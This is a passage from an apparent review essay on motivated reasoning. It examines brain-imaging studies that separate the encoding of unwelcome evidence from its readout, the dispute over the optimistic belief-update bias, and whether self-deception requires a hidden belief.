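Park and colleagues focused on a group of visual areas in and around the intraparietal sulcus, towards the back of the brain, which they call dorsal visual cortex. They chose these areas in advance because earlier work had shown that they help locate things by sight. Information about each disc peaked roughly 150 milliseconds after it appeared, far too quickly for fMRI to separate one disc from the next.

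The researchers divided positions, responses and estimates into three bins each and counted how often each combination occurred. With a couple of hundred trials per condition, even unrelated variables will seem to share some information by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the trials 100 times and subtracted the average shared information in the shuffled data from their results.

For the seventh and eighth discs, they found no significant difference in encoding between consistent and inconsistent discs in the 29 people with enough trials. To measure how strongly this supports there being no difference, they calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

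| Condition | Bayes factor | How much better "no difference" predicts the data | Probability of "no difference", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.210 | 4.8 times | 83% |
| Choice | 0.359 | 2.8 times | 74% |

Park and colleagues describe the first result as strong support and the second as weak. They also write that their findings "refute the selective encoding scenario", which goes too far, especially for the choice condition. Their best argument is that encoding in the choice condition was, if anything, slightly better for inconsistent discs. If a real difference exists but went undetected, it is more likely to favor inconsistent discs, the opposite of what a failure to encode them would predict.

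Intersection information, by contrast, was significantly higher for consistent discs in both conditions. The difference was largest in dorsal visual cortex and also appeared in the neighbouring inferior parietal cortex. It didn't appear for discs shown before the choice or cue. The researchers found similar results with a simpler analysis, in which they trained a decoder to predict a disc's position from brain activity, then tested how closely its predictions matched the person's final estimates.

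People with a larger drop in intersection information also had a larger bias in behaviour. Differences in *I(S;R)* didn't predict the bias in this way. This is what you would expect if the bias came from readout.

Eye movements are unlikely to explain this result, though they might explain much of the other work on motivated seeing. Participants had to keep looking at the central point, and the researchers discarded trials with eye movements of more than 1.5 degrees. Participants could still have paid less attention to discs on the unchosen side without moving their eyes, but if they did, this didn't measurably reduce how well the brain encoded those discs.

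### A readout pointing the wrong way

Park and colleagues use geometry to explain how evidence can be fully present in a brain area and yet lose much of its effect. The activity of two groups of neurons can be plotted as a point on a plane, with the first group's activity on the horizontal axis and the second group's on the vertical axis. If a disc at 20 degrees moves the point 20 units to the right, all the evidence about the disc lies along the horizontal axis.

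The rest of the brain uses this activity by measuring how far the point has moved in some direction, which we can call the readout direction. If that direction is at an angle θ to the evidence, a disc at *s* degrees contributes

$$s \cos\theta$$

to the answer. If the two are aligned, the cosine is 1 and the disc contributes its full 20 units. If the readout direction turns by 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5 and the disc contributes 10. At 90 degrees it contributes nothing.

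A researcher who trains a decoder on the discs' positions will find the horizontal axis and measure movement along it. The decoder will recover 20 whichever way the brain's own readout points. To put this in terms of information, suppose that the discs' positions have a standard deviation of 20, and that random noise of the same size affects the activity in every direction:

| | Readout aligned | Readout turned by 60 degrees |
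|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a decoder recovers from a disc at 20 degrees | 20 | 20 |
| Contribution of the disc to the answer | 20 | 10 |
| Information about the disc available to a decoder | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Information about the disc that reaches the answer | 0.50 bits | 0.16 bits |

The disc's contribution halves, but the information that reaches the answer falls by about two-thirds, because the signal shrinks while the readout noise stays the same.

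Extra noise at a later stage would also reduce the information reaching the answer, but a rotation is the better explanation. Such noise should also weaken the overall link between parietal activity and the estimate, *I(R;E)*, and Park and colleagues found no clear effect of consistency on that link, although this evidence is again the absence of a significant difference.

### Why the dot experiment doesn't contradict the disc experiment

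In the two MEG studies, Rollwage found that the brain's response to contrary evidence almost disappeared after a confident choice, while Park found that the brain encoded such evidence normally. These results may not conflict, because Rollwage's classifier predicted choices from sensors across the whole head. It could therefore have combined early activity that represented the motion with later activity that reflected the developing decision.

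For example, suppose that a classifier averages an encoding signal and a decision signal, and that contrary evidence normally produces 20 units of each, for an output of 20. If the brain encodes the evidence fully but doesn't use it, the signals are 20 and 0, and the output is 10. If the brain encodes only half of the evidence but uses all of that half, the signals are 10 and 10, and the output is also 10. The researchers would see the same drop in both cases. Park and colleagues make the same general point, that researchers can't tell from selective accumulation of evidence whether the selection happens at encoding or readout.

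Rollwage's slopes were nearly flat, though, rather than halved, so encoding could have been intact only if the classifier depended almost entirely on the later signal. That is plausible, because the sensors that contributed most were over the centre and back of the head, where earlier EEG studies had found a signal that grows as a decision develops.

The studies also differ in how confident people were. Rollwage found a large effect only after confident choices. In the trials that Park analysed, the hidden average was close to the line, and people's choices were right only 59% of the time, so many were probably little better than guesses. Commitment might reduce encoding only when people are confident. Park and colleagues could test this by asking people to rate their confidence after the sixth disc and comparing encoding after confident and unconfident choices.

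### How much depends on the encoding result

The finding that readout was worse for inconsistent discs partly follows from the behavioural results. Intersection information can't exceed *I(S;E)*, the influence of the disc on the final estimate. Park and colleagues had already shown that inconsistent discs had less influence, so an area that encodes them will usually have lower intersection information too. For the same reason, the correlation between people's neural and behavioural biases partly follows from how intersection information is defined. The case for a readout bias therefore depends mainly on the finding that encoding did *not* fall, which has the weakest statistical support. The brain maps add some evidence, since many visual areas encoded the discs but the difference in intersection information was largest in parietal cortex.

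Park and colleagues' measure of encoding could also have missed a loss of information. They summarised each area's activity as up to 15 components, calculated the information in each one separately and averaged the results. Suppose one component carries the disc's position plus some noise, and another carries the position minus the same noise. Each alone gives a poor estimate of the position, but adding them cancels the noise and gives the position exactly. If inconsistent discs disrupted this relationship between components, information could be lost without changing the average. They acknowledge that they can't exclude this, but consider it unlikely.

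All three quantities are also correlational, so a brain area that only carries a copy of the evidence can score as highly as one that contributes to the estimate. Pica and colleagues recommend combining the measure with direct interventions on neural activity, such as optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons. Researchers could compute the same quantities in a language model, where interventions are easier.

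Park and colleagues also conclude that people should be able to correct a bias in readout more easily than one in encoding. This is partly right, because people can't use information they never encoded. But the researchers didn't test whether a warning or a payment would reduce the bias. The seventh and eighth discs appeared and disappeared within about 300 milliseconds, which left little time to notice and resist the bias. They also measured encoding in the half-second after each disc, and didn't test whether people could still remember an inconsistent disc later, when they might want to reconsider.

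### Commitment in place of desire

Neither MEG study gave anyone a reason to hope for one answer. Rollwage and colleagues chose moving dots deliberately because people are personally invested in their political opinions, which makes it hard to separate the causes of bias. They paid participants according to

$$\text{points} = 100 \times \big[1 - (\text{correct} - \text{confidence})^2\big]$$

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who was 80% confident earned 96 points if she was right and 36 if she was wrong, whether the dots moved left or right. Park's participants received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing all the sessions.

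The bias apparently didn't require people to want their first answer to be right, because participants in the cue condition had chosen nothing and still neglected discs that disagreed with the cue. The bias was stronger after a choice, perhaps because people were somewhat attached to their own judgement. But everyone did the cue sessions before the choice sessions, so practice or boredom could also have contributed to the difference.

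A wish might act at a different stage from a commitment. When Leong's participants stood to gain from seeing a face or a scene, activity in their visual cortex shifted slightly towards the category they hoped for, which may be a sign of bias at encoding. Researchers could test this by adding Leong's type of bet to Park's task, so that participants hoped the hidden average was on one side. If *I(S;R)* fell for unwelcome discs, the wish would be interfering with encoding. If only the intersection information fell, wishes and commitments would probably work in similar ways.

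Outside the laboratory, an earlier commitment to a view and a desire for it to be true usually occur together. The supporter who rated her politician's contradiction as a 2 had publicly backed him for years and also wanted him to be honest. Her earlier commitment could have made her give less weight to the September vote even if she had stopped caring whether he looked good.

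## Updating beliefs after good and bad news

Park's and Rollwage's participants had no reason to be upset if evidence contradicted them, but in the belief-update task, researchers give people unwelcome news and measure how much it changes their minds. A participant sees the name of a misfortune, such as burglary or Alzheimer's disease, and estimates her chance of experiencing it. The researchers then show her the base rate (how often it happens to people in similar circumstances), and she later estimates her risk again.

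The estimation error is the distance between her first estimate and the base rate:

$$\text{estimation error} = |\text{first estimate} - \text{base rate}|$$

The update is the distance she then moves, counted as positive if she moves in the direction of the base rate. After good news it is her first estimate minus her second, and after bad news it is her second minus her first. Here are two trials with invented numbers:

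| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of her risk | 50% | 10% |
| Base rate | 30% | 30% |
| Estimation error | 20 points | 20 points |
| Second estimate | 36% | 16% |
| Update | 14 points | 6 points |

Both errors are the same size, but she moves 70% of the way to the base rate after good news and only 30% after bad news.

### Nineteen people and eighty misfortunes

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, used fMRI to scan 19 people aged 19 to 27 as they estimated their chance of experiencing each of 80 misfortunes and then saw its base rate. The base rates were between 10% and 70%. In half of the trials, participants estimated the chance that the misfortune would *not* happen, so good news was sometimes a higher number than they had expected and sometimes a lower one.

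Fifteen of the 19 people updated their estimates more after good news than after bad news. For each extra point of estimation error, people moved a further 0.72 points after good news and 0.33 points after bad news, and all 19 showed a difference in this direction.

The researchers then looked for regions where activity when the base rate appeared varied with the size of the error. After good news, larger errors went with more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, the medial and superior frontal cortex, and the right cerebellum. After bad news, larger errors went with less activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus. This region tracked bad news more weakly in the 11 people who scored above average on an optimism questionnaire than in the 8 who scored below it. Neural tracking of good news was about equal in the two groups. People with a larger update bias also tended to have weaker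 tracking of bad news (a correlation of 0.45).

Sharot and colleagues conclude that people stay optimistic because the brain fails to code errors that call for pessimism. The behavioural difference is large for such a small sample, but the links with optimism are fragile. The comparison of 11 people with 8 only just reaches significance, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.76. Splitting people at the average is also crude, like the median split in Leong's study of immigration videos. *No Evidence for the Involvement of Cognitive Immunisation in Updating Beliefs* reports three experiments in which optimism didn't predict how people updated beliefs about themselves. It also cites other studies, by some of the same researchers, that found no link when they treated optimism as a continuous score.

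### The same task in people with depression

People with depression may discount bad news less than healthy people do. In *Losing the rose tinted glasses*, Garrett, Sharot and colleagues (2014) gave the task to 15 unmedicated people with depression and 14 healthy people. Thirteen of the 14 healthy people updated their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, compared with 9 of the 15 patients. The groups responded similarly to good news, but the patients updated more than the healthy people after bad news.

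Activity in the right inferior parietal lobule fell as bad-news errors grew, and it tracked those errors more closely in the patients. The same was true of the right inferior frontal gyrus, which the researchers had chosen in advance because of the 2011 result. This partly replicates that result, although a whole-brain search for areas that tracked bad news across both groups did not find the frontal region.

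Garrett and colleagues describe the patients' updating as unbiased, which is a strong word given that 15 people were too few to detect a difference reliably and most of them still leaned towards good news. Twelve of the 15 were only mildly or moderately depressed, and every event in the study was a misfortune. *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, a news report (Dolan, 2026), describes a more recent study in which people with symptoms of depression were too pessimistic about positive future events. The patients may therefore have been accurate about misfortunes such as burglary but not about future events in general.

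### Whether people encoded the bad news

The scans measured how closely brain activity tracked the error, which is the gap between the news and the participant's earlier estimate, rather than the news itself. To register the error, a participant has to take in the 30%, remember that she said 10%, and compare them. Weak tracking could mean that she barely took in the 30%, that she took it in but never made the comparison, or that she made the comparison but gave it little weight. The first would be a failure of encoding, and the last a failure of readout.

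Both teams tested memory to help distinguish failing to take in bad news from taking it in but not using it. After the scan, participants tried to recall each base rate, and Sharot and colleagues found that they remembered good and bad news equally well. In the depression study, recall was off by about 11 percentage points on average, whether the news was good or bad and whether or not the person was depressed. People seem to have encoded the bad news and then not used it.

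However, participants in both scanning studies saw every base rate again after giving their second estimate. They could have missed a number the first time, failed to update, and learned it on the second showing. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) avoided this problem by showing 32 people each base rate only once. Their recall was off by 14.1 points after good news and 13.5 after bad news, again not a significant difference.

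This is the best memory evidence, but it has two weaknesses. First, recall was poor for everything. If base rates were spread evenly between 10% and 70%, someone who had forgotten all of them and always answered 40% would be off by 15 points on average. When people recall the rates this badly, the test could easily miss a difference in encoding. Second, the researchers ignored the direction of each mistake. If the base rate is 30% on four trials, a participant might recall it as 16% and 44% on the two good-news trials, and as 16% on both bad-news trials. Her average error would be 14 points for both kinds of news, even though she consistently remembered the bad news as milder than it was.

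Some of the brain data also point to readout. Garrett and colleagues found two other regions, in the superior temporal and superior frontal gyri, where activity *rose* with bad-news errors, with no difference between patients and healthy people. If healthy people had failed to take in the bad news at all, their tracking should have been weaker there too. With 29 participants, this is only mild evidence. A better test would decode the base rate itself from brain activity, much as Park's group decoded the positions of discs, and check whether decoding gets worse when the number is unwelcome.

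### How an unbiased person could look optimistic

Shah, Harris and colleagues argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that there may be no bias to locate, because perfectly rational people would also seem optimistic on this task.

A rational estimate of your own risk combines the average risk with what you know about yourself. In terms of odds, where a probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), this is

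$$\text{own odds} = \text{average odds} \times \text{LR}$$

Here LR is a likelihood ratio that expresses how your circumstances change the risk. Suppose two people both live on an upper floor and both correctly believe that this halves their odds of burglary, so LR is 0.5. They have different ideas of the average risk, and both then learn that it is 30%. A rational person replaces her old figure for the average with the new one and keeps her LR:

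| | First resident | Second resident |
|---|---|---|
| What she thought the average risk was | 50% | 10% |
| First estimate of her own risk | 33% | 5% |
| Rational second estimate | 18% | 18% |
| Type of news | Good | Bad |
| Update | 16 points | 12 points |

Both residents were wrong about the average by 20 points and corrected themselves perfectly, yet the one who received good news changed their estimate more. Comparing these changes with estimation errors is even more misleading, because the task calculates the errors from people's estimates of their own risk, so the first resident's error is only 3 points and the second's is 25. The same arithmetic would have suggested pessimism if the event had been pleasant.

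The task can also put a trial in the wrong category. Suppose someone estimates her own risk at 10% and the average at 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. The researchers would record this as bad news because 30% is higher than 10%. But it is good news for her because the average is lower than she thought, and if she were rational she would lower her own estimate to about 7%.

This could also affect the brain results. On that trial the researchers would look for a response to 20 points of bad news in someone who has just received 10 points of good news. People who think they are much safer than average will have more of these mislabelled trials, so their brains will seem to track bad news poorly. Optimists probably hold this belief more often than other people, and patients with depression less often. The 2011 and depression studies didn't ask participants what they thought the average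 was, so they can't rule this explanation out. Shah and colleagues go further and call the brain-imaging data from this task uninterpretable, in a statement quoted by Neuroskeptic (2016) in *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?*.

Harris (2015), in *Questioning Optimism*, recommends testing positive events as well as negative ones. A statistical artefact depends on the numbers, so it should push estimates the same way for both, while optimism should push them in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues ran five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating. People seemed optimistic about negative events and pessimistic about positive ones, as the artefact would make them seem. Some of the same researchers also looked for a motivational bias in how people compare their own risks with other people's, and didn't find one (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017, *Unrealistic comparative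 optimism*).

### The replies from Garrett and Sharot

Garrett and Sharot (2017) answer each of these points in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. On mislabelled trials, they cite their 2014 experiment, in which participants also estimated the average risk. When the trials were sorted by that estimate, participants still showed a clear bias in how they updated their estimates of their own risk. Garrett and Sharot say that only a small number of trials change category, but in a later study of theirs, a quarter of the trials they analysed did.

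Garrett and Sharot also dispute the likelihood ratios. The artefact looks like optimism only if most ratios are below 1. Shah's group had simulated people whose ratios averaged 0.70, but the average was 1.12 in Garrett and Sharot's data and 1.55 in another laboratory's. However, most ratios can be below 1 even when the average is above it, because a few large ratios can dominate an average. For example, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3 average 1.125. In the 2014 experiment, 84% of participants thought themselves safer than average, which is consistent with most ratios being below 1.

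Their better argument uses individual trials instead of averages. They calculated how much each person should have changed her belief on each trial, given her own likelihood ratio, and compared this with how much she did change it. People fell short of the rational update by more after bad news than after good news.

Garrett and Sharot argue that the apparent pessimism about positive events came from the materials. Shah's group had made up statistics for some positive events, and had included events such as receiving a present, which nearly everyone expects to happen in their lifetime. Most of the base rates were also low, which left people more room to lower their estimates than to raise them. Garrett and Sharot simulated people who moved their estimates a random part of the way towards the base rate. With the low base rates, the simulated people seemed optimistic about negative events and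 pessimistic about positive ones in all 1,000 simulations. With base rates centred on the middle of the scale, a significant bias appeared in only 5% of simulations.

They then collected their own base rates by asking 227 people which everyday events had happened to them in the past four weeks. With these rates, a new group showed optimistic updating for both positive and negative events, as Harris's check requires.

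Both sides now seem to agree that unbiased people can look optimistic on a badly designed version of the task, but they disagree about whether the original version was badly designed. The averages that Garrett and Sharot report for 2014 imply that its base rates had a mean of about 31%, below the scale's midpoint of 40%. But estimation errors in that study were similar after good news (20 points) and bad news (19 points), so a difference in how much room people had to update their estimates probably doesn't explain the bias.

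A drug experiment is also hard to explain as an artefact. Shah (2012), in *Toward a Neurobiology of Unrealistic Optimism*, describes how Sharot's group gave people L-DOPA, which raises dopamine levels, on one day and a placebo on another. L-DOPA reduced updating after bad news and left updating after good news unchanged. The arithmetic of the task was the same on both days, so it shouldn't produce this difference. The experiment shows that brain chemistry affects how people use bad news, but not that they were biased on the placebo day or that wishful thinking was responsible. Shah, who later led the 2016 critique, concluded at the time that the optimism bias was robust, but warned about using only negative events.

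### Events that nobody minds

In 2022, Burton, Shah, Harris and Hahn asked people about neutral events, to remove any wish for a particular outcome that could cause asymmetric updating. They reported that people still updated more on learning that an event was less likely than they had thought. When the event is a misfortune, this pattern looks like optimism.

Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment. They object that the main analysis let people differ in how much they updated but not in how lopsided their updating was, which makes false positives more likely. The average base rate was again low, near 30% on a scale from 0% to 100%, and participants had only about seven neutral trials in each direction. When they combined all four of Burton's experiments, three of the four other analyses were not significant.

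However, those three p-values were 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, and the fourth was 0.001, which is a poor basis for saying that the data contain no effect. The objection about base rates is stronger because it explains why an effect might appear without any real asymmetry in how people learn.

In the new experiment, 100 people judged how likely everyday events such as buying laundry detergent were, on the original scale of 3% to 77%. The main analysis found no asymmetry for the events they rated as neutral (p = 0.74). Three other analyses did find one. In two of them, people used a larger share of the update they should have made when the event was *more* likely than expected, and in the third they did so when it was less likely. These conflicting results rather support the 2016 claim by Shah's group that every available technique has important weaknesses.

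Other work hasn't settled the dispute. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* found widespread conservatism, meaning that people changed their beliefs less than the rational standard requires. It also cites work by Shah's group as a reason to doubt much of the evidence for an optimism bias. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, found a similar artefact in a different task, where people repeatedly choose between two options with unknown chances of a reward. A rational learner changes her beliefs less and less as she gains experience, whatever the outcome. The standard model of this task assumes a constant learning rate, and fitting it to a rational learner's choices makes her seem to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones.

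In some versions of the belief-update task, people probably do update their beliefs more after good news than after bad. The difference remained when studies used positive events and when they compared the update on each trial with a rational standard, but its size is uncertain. The brain findings are less secure than the behavioural ones because they come from small samples and from studies that didn't record what participants thought the average risk was.

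### Different updates without any motive

Even if people really do update differently after good and bad news, the difference needn't come from what they want to be true. The objection from the 1970s that different starting beliefs could explain the results applies here too, and those beliefs include how far to trust a source. James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this objection about climate change in 2019, and Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised it about experiments on political reasoning in 2020.

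Take the supporter whose politician may have voted to draw down the pension fund, and a neighbour of hers. Both think at first that there is a 50% chance he did it. A newspaper then reports that he did. Both believe that the paper would run this story 80% of the time if it were true. The neighbour thinks it would run the story 10% of the time if it were false. The supporter has seen the paper misquote him before, and puts this figure at 60%. By Bayes' rule, the neighbour should now believe the story with probability

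$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 89\%$$

and the supporter with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 57\%$$

The neighbour's belief shifts by 39 points and the supporter's by 7, and neither calculation includes what anyone wants. If part of the brain responds to surprise in proportion to how much a person trusts the source, the supporter's scan would also show a weaker response to the bad news.

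Asking people how good they think the evidence is doesn't help, because a rational person whose prior favored the opposite conclusion would also rate unwelcome evidence as poor. Suppose two readers think there is a 50% chance that a study is reliable. A reliable study always reaches the right answer, and an unreliable one does no better than a coin toss. After seeing the result, a reader who was already 90% sure of the study's conclusion should think it 64% likely that the study is reliable, while a reader who gave the conclusion only a 10% chance should think it 17% likely.

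The belief-update task has the same weakness. Garrett and Sharot point out that a participant can remember a base rate perfectly and still doubt it, perhaps because she thinks she has newer information. Their participants also revised their estimates of the average risk. These revisions seemed optimistic, but the bias disappeared when the researchers sorted trials by those estimates and controlled for differences such as the number of good-news and bad-news trials. A bias remained only in estimates of personal risk, where people have private knowledge that might justify ignoring an average.

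Optimism could partly be a prior belief. In *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, optimistic people overestimated how often an abstract shape would lead to a reward, but only while they were uncertain about it. This is what we would expect if they had started with a hopeful guess and then learned normally, without distorting the evidence. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (2025) instead treats optimism as a bias that distorts how people interpret each new observation.

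### Designs that separate a wish from a prior

Researchers can calculate what each person should conclude if they measure that person's belief in the claim and trust in the source before showing the evidence. The comparison with rational updates in the belief-update task leaves out trust, because it assumes that people should accept the base rate completely. People who trust unexpectedly high risks less than unexpectedly low ones will therefore look biased.

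Participants have less reason to doubt that information applies to them when it is about them personally rather than an average. Garrett and Sharot describe an experiment in which the economists Eil and Rao told people how they compared with others in intelligence and attractiveness. People changed their minds more when the comparison was flattering, though they could still have had reasons to distrust an unflattering one.

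To test for motivated reasoning, it is better to reverse what people want to be true than only to measure what they believe. The belief-update task can do this by including both positive and negative events, provided the two sets have similar base rates and equally credible sources. Neutral events provide a baseline. They would be most useful mixed with negative events in a single experiment, so that the same people rate both on the same scale and researchers analyze both in the same way.

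The cleanest method is to randomly assign what participants want to be true. Leong's uninformative bets did this by making a participant hope for a face on one trial and a scene on the next. Researchers can't do the same with party loyalty because people aren't assigned to parties, and partisans have already spent years reading different things.

Random assignment also helps rule out motivated priors, which measuring priors can't do. The supporter may distrust the newspaper because it misquotes her politician, or because she has spent years looking for reasons to dismiss what it prints about him. Her 57% is the rational answer in either case, even if a wish led her to put the chance of a false story at 60%. Someone who began hoping for a face four seconds ago hasn't had time to build up beliefs like that.

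## Self-deception: looking for knowledge that a person denies

Someone who discounts bad news may never come to believe it. According to one influential view, however, self-deceivers unconsciously believe what they deny, so a good enough brain scan might detect that belief. Other theorists think that most self-deceivers have no such belief to detect.

### One belief or two

Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, give the best-known definition with a hidden belief. A self-deceived person must meet four criteria:

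- She holds two contradictory beliefs.
- She holds them at the same time.
- She is unaware of holding one of them.
- A motive explains why she is unaware of it.

To be deceiving herself, the supporter who rated her politician's contradiction a 2 would have to believe both that he broke his promise about the pension fund and that he kept it. She would also have to be unaware of the first belief because she doesn't want it to be true.

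This definition is based on ordinary deception, in which a liar knows the truth and a victim doesn't. When the liar and the victim are the same person, it is hard to see how that person could believe something and its opposite at once, or fall for a trick they know they are playing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-deception, these paradoxes have led a minority of philosophers to doubt that self-deception is possible.

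The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks it is a mistake to compare self-deception to lying to other people. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) argues that ordinary self-deception needs neither a hidden belief nor an intention to deceive. He proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for someone to deceive herself into a belief: the belief is false, her motives bias how she handles the relevant evidence, this biased handling causes the belief, and the evidence she has better supports the opposite conclusion.

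His main example is Sam, who has believed for years that his wife Sally would never have an affair. Sally now comes home late about two nights a week, and a friend has seen her at a theatre with a Mr Jones. Sam reasons that if she were having an affair she would hide it, so meeting Jones in public shows that nothing is going on. He is wrong, but he never believes that she is having an affair.

Mele supports this account with an experiment that Kunda published in 1987. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while consumption made little difference among the men. When the article described a milder danger, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The threatened women may have looked harder for flaws or read less carefully,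 and they could have done either without first accepting the article's claim and then hiding this from themselves.

Sackeim and Gur, in a commentary published with Mele's article, ask how anyone can stop thinking about threatening information without recognising, at some level, what conclusion they are approaching. Mele answers that evidence can be threatening even if you don't believe what it suggests. Sam might find it unpleasant to think about Mr Jones, and his attention might drift before he reaches any conclusion.

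This answer seems right for many cases, and it also explains behaviour that looks like evidence of a hidden belief. Suppose that Sam says his wife is faithful but also checks her story about working late. Mele points out that he may simply suspect her. If *q* is the probability that Sam gives to an affair, *b* is how much he would gain by discovering it early, and *c* is the cost of checking, he has reason to check whenever

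$$q \times b > c$$

If *b* is ten times *c*, he should check her story when he thinks an affair is more than 10% likely. If he thinks it is 30% likely, he would check and still sincerely say that she is faithful, because he thinks that is 70% likely.

Mele treats believing something as giving it a probability above 50%. Someone with one consistent set of probabilities can't give more than 50% both to there being an affair and to there not being one. Gur and Sackeim's account therefore needs something like two sets. For example, what Sam says might depend on a set that puts the probability of an affair at 10%, while his other reactions depend on a set that puts it at 80%. Mele accepts that this may be possible, but he challenged his critics to provide convincing evidence that it happens.

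### What each view predicts a scanner would find

Suppose that researchers could decode both the evidence Sam has seen and the conclusion he has drawn from it. The two views predict different results:

| | Hidden belief | Biased handling of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, such as the theatre visit | Encoded | Encoded fully, partly or not at all |
| Unwelcome conclusion, that Sally is having an affair | Encoded, and affecting something Sam does | Absent, or present only as a suspicion |
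| Sam's denial | Sincere, but contradicts one of his beliefs | Sincere, and matches his only belief |

They clearly disagree only about the unwelcome conclusion, so finding the theatre visit in Sam's brain with a decoder would fit both. In Park's experiment, for example, people's brains apparently encoded the discs that contradicted an earlier choice, but people then gave those discs less weight. This is biased readout, and it gives no reason to think they secretly believed the opposite of their answers.

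Researchers also have to rule out a third possibility, that Sam knows about the affair and is lying, because a decoder would find the unwelcome conclusion in that case too. Lying differs from a hidden belief in whether Sam is aware of what he knows, and researchers usually find that out by asking him.

### Failing to recognise your own voice

Gur and Sackeim tested their definition by playing people recordings of their own and other people's voices. Listeners said whether each voice was their own while the researchers measured how well their skin conducted electricity. Skin conductance changes with sweating and is a common sign of arousal. People sometimes denied that their own voice was theirs even though their skin responded as it usually does when people recognise a voice. The researchers took the denial as evidence of one belief and the skin response as evidence of the opposite.

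In Gur and Sackeim's first experiment, with 60 students, several measures indicated that the students were unaware of their mistakes. The evidence for a motive was only correlational, so in a second experiment the researchers had another 60 students experience either success or failure before the test. Students who had failed misidentified their own voices more often, and those who had succeeded misidentified other people's more often. The researchers concluded that some of these mistakes were self-deception.

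Inferring a belief from a skin response is the weakest step. Mele suggests that skin may respond to a familiar voice at a lower threshold than even unconscious recognition requires. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this could explain. In the model, each recording produces a feeling of familiarity that averages 2 for the listener's own voice and 0 for a stranger's, with a standard deviation of 1. The listener says "mine" if the feeling is above 1, and her skin responds if it is above 0.5.

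A person will deny that her own voice is hers 16% of the time, and her skin will respond in 58% of those denials. Although her answer and her skin response conflict in those cases, both depend on the same feeling, and she does not hold a second belief.

The same model can reproduce the effects of success and failure. Suppose that failure makes her more reluctant to say "mine", and success makes her readier to say it:

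| | Familiarity needed to say "mine" | Denies her own voice | Claims a stranger's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| After failure | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| No pretreatment | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| After success | 0.5 | 7% | 31% |

This change could well be motivated, since someone who has just failed may not want to hear herself. But it would be a shift in how much evidence she requires, like the shifted starting point in the drift-diffusion model, and she would not need to hide a belief.

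In *Voice recognition and self-deception*, Gibbins and Douglas (1985) tried the test with voices other than the listener's own and got almost exactly the same results. According to Mele, these voices belonged to acquaintances. People presumably have much less reason to deny hearing an acquaintance than to deny hearing themselves, so the mismatch between what they say and their skin response probably doesn't depend on a threat to the self. Gibbins and Douglas also offer other explanations for the evidence about motives. Mele adds that even if the skin response did show a belief, it might only be the belief that the voice is familiar, which doesn't contradict "that isn't me".

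Sackeim and Gur objected that Mele seemed to accept only what people say as evidence of what they believe, which would make it impossible to test for a hidden belief. Mele replied that physiological tests can provide evidence of beliefs, but that the skin-response test doesn't. Mele's position is the better one, and he notes that Sackeim had granted in 1988 that skin responses may not demonstrate belief.

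The biologist Robert Trivers adopted Gur and Sackeim's definition for his theory that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others. He argues that people who don't consciously know they are lying won't give themselves away by sweating or looking shifty. Mele points out that Trivers's argument works better if self-deceived people have no hidden belief. If an unconscious belief makes the skin respond, as Gur and Sackeim claim, it could expose a liar too.

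### Holding an arm in cold water

George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tried to demonstrate self-deception through behaviour instead of skin responses. Their participants held a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer bear it. The researchers then told some of them that tolerating the cold for longer was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others that a shorter time was a sign of one. On a second attempt, participants tended to shift their tolerance in the direction they had been told was healthy, but most denied having tried to.

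Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of these people believed they hadn't tried to change their tolerance while unconsciously believing that they had. Mele accepts that they tried and that most of the denials were sincere, but doesn't think they needed to believe, even unconsciously, that they were trying. They wanted a healthy heart and thought that tolerating the water for longer would be a sign of one, which is enough to explain why they kept their arms in it.

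He draws a comparison with a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, but thinks she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. She is wrong about her motive, and nothing in her behaviour suggests that she also holds the correct belief. People can therefore lack knowledge about themselves that an observer would expect them to have. This means a decoder trained to detect the motive could succeed without finding any belief about it.

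### Patients who deny that they are paralysed

Some people who are paralysed on one side of the body are unaware of it, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes patients who say that they can raise the paralysed arm, walk or climb stairs. When they try and fail, they often still deny the problem or claim to have moved. *The neurological implications of metacognition* reports the condition in 10% to 18% of people with weakness on one side soon after a stroke.

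Some of these patients behave as if they partly know about their paralysis. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* mentions patients who deny it but avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb, and others who deny it but approach physical tasks in a way that allows for it. Suppose a patient says both arms work, but grips a tray in the middle with one hand when asked to carry it. He has apparently used information about his arm to plan the movement, although he doesn't report it.

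Nardone and colleagues looked for such knowledge in a 2007 reaction-time experiment (*Implicit Selective Attention*). Patients who denied their paralysis responded to targets while distracting words appeared. They were slower than healthy people when the words concerned paralysis, but not when the words were emotionally neutral, which suggests that the words about paralysis meant something to them.

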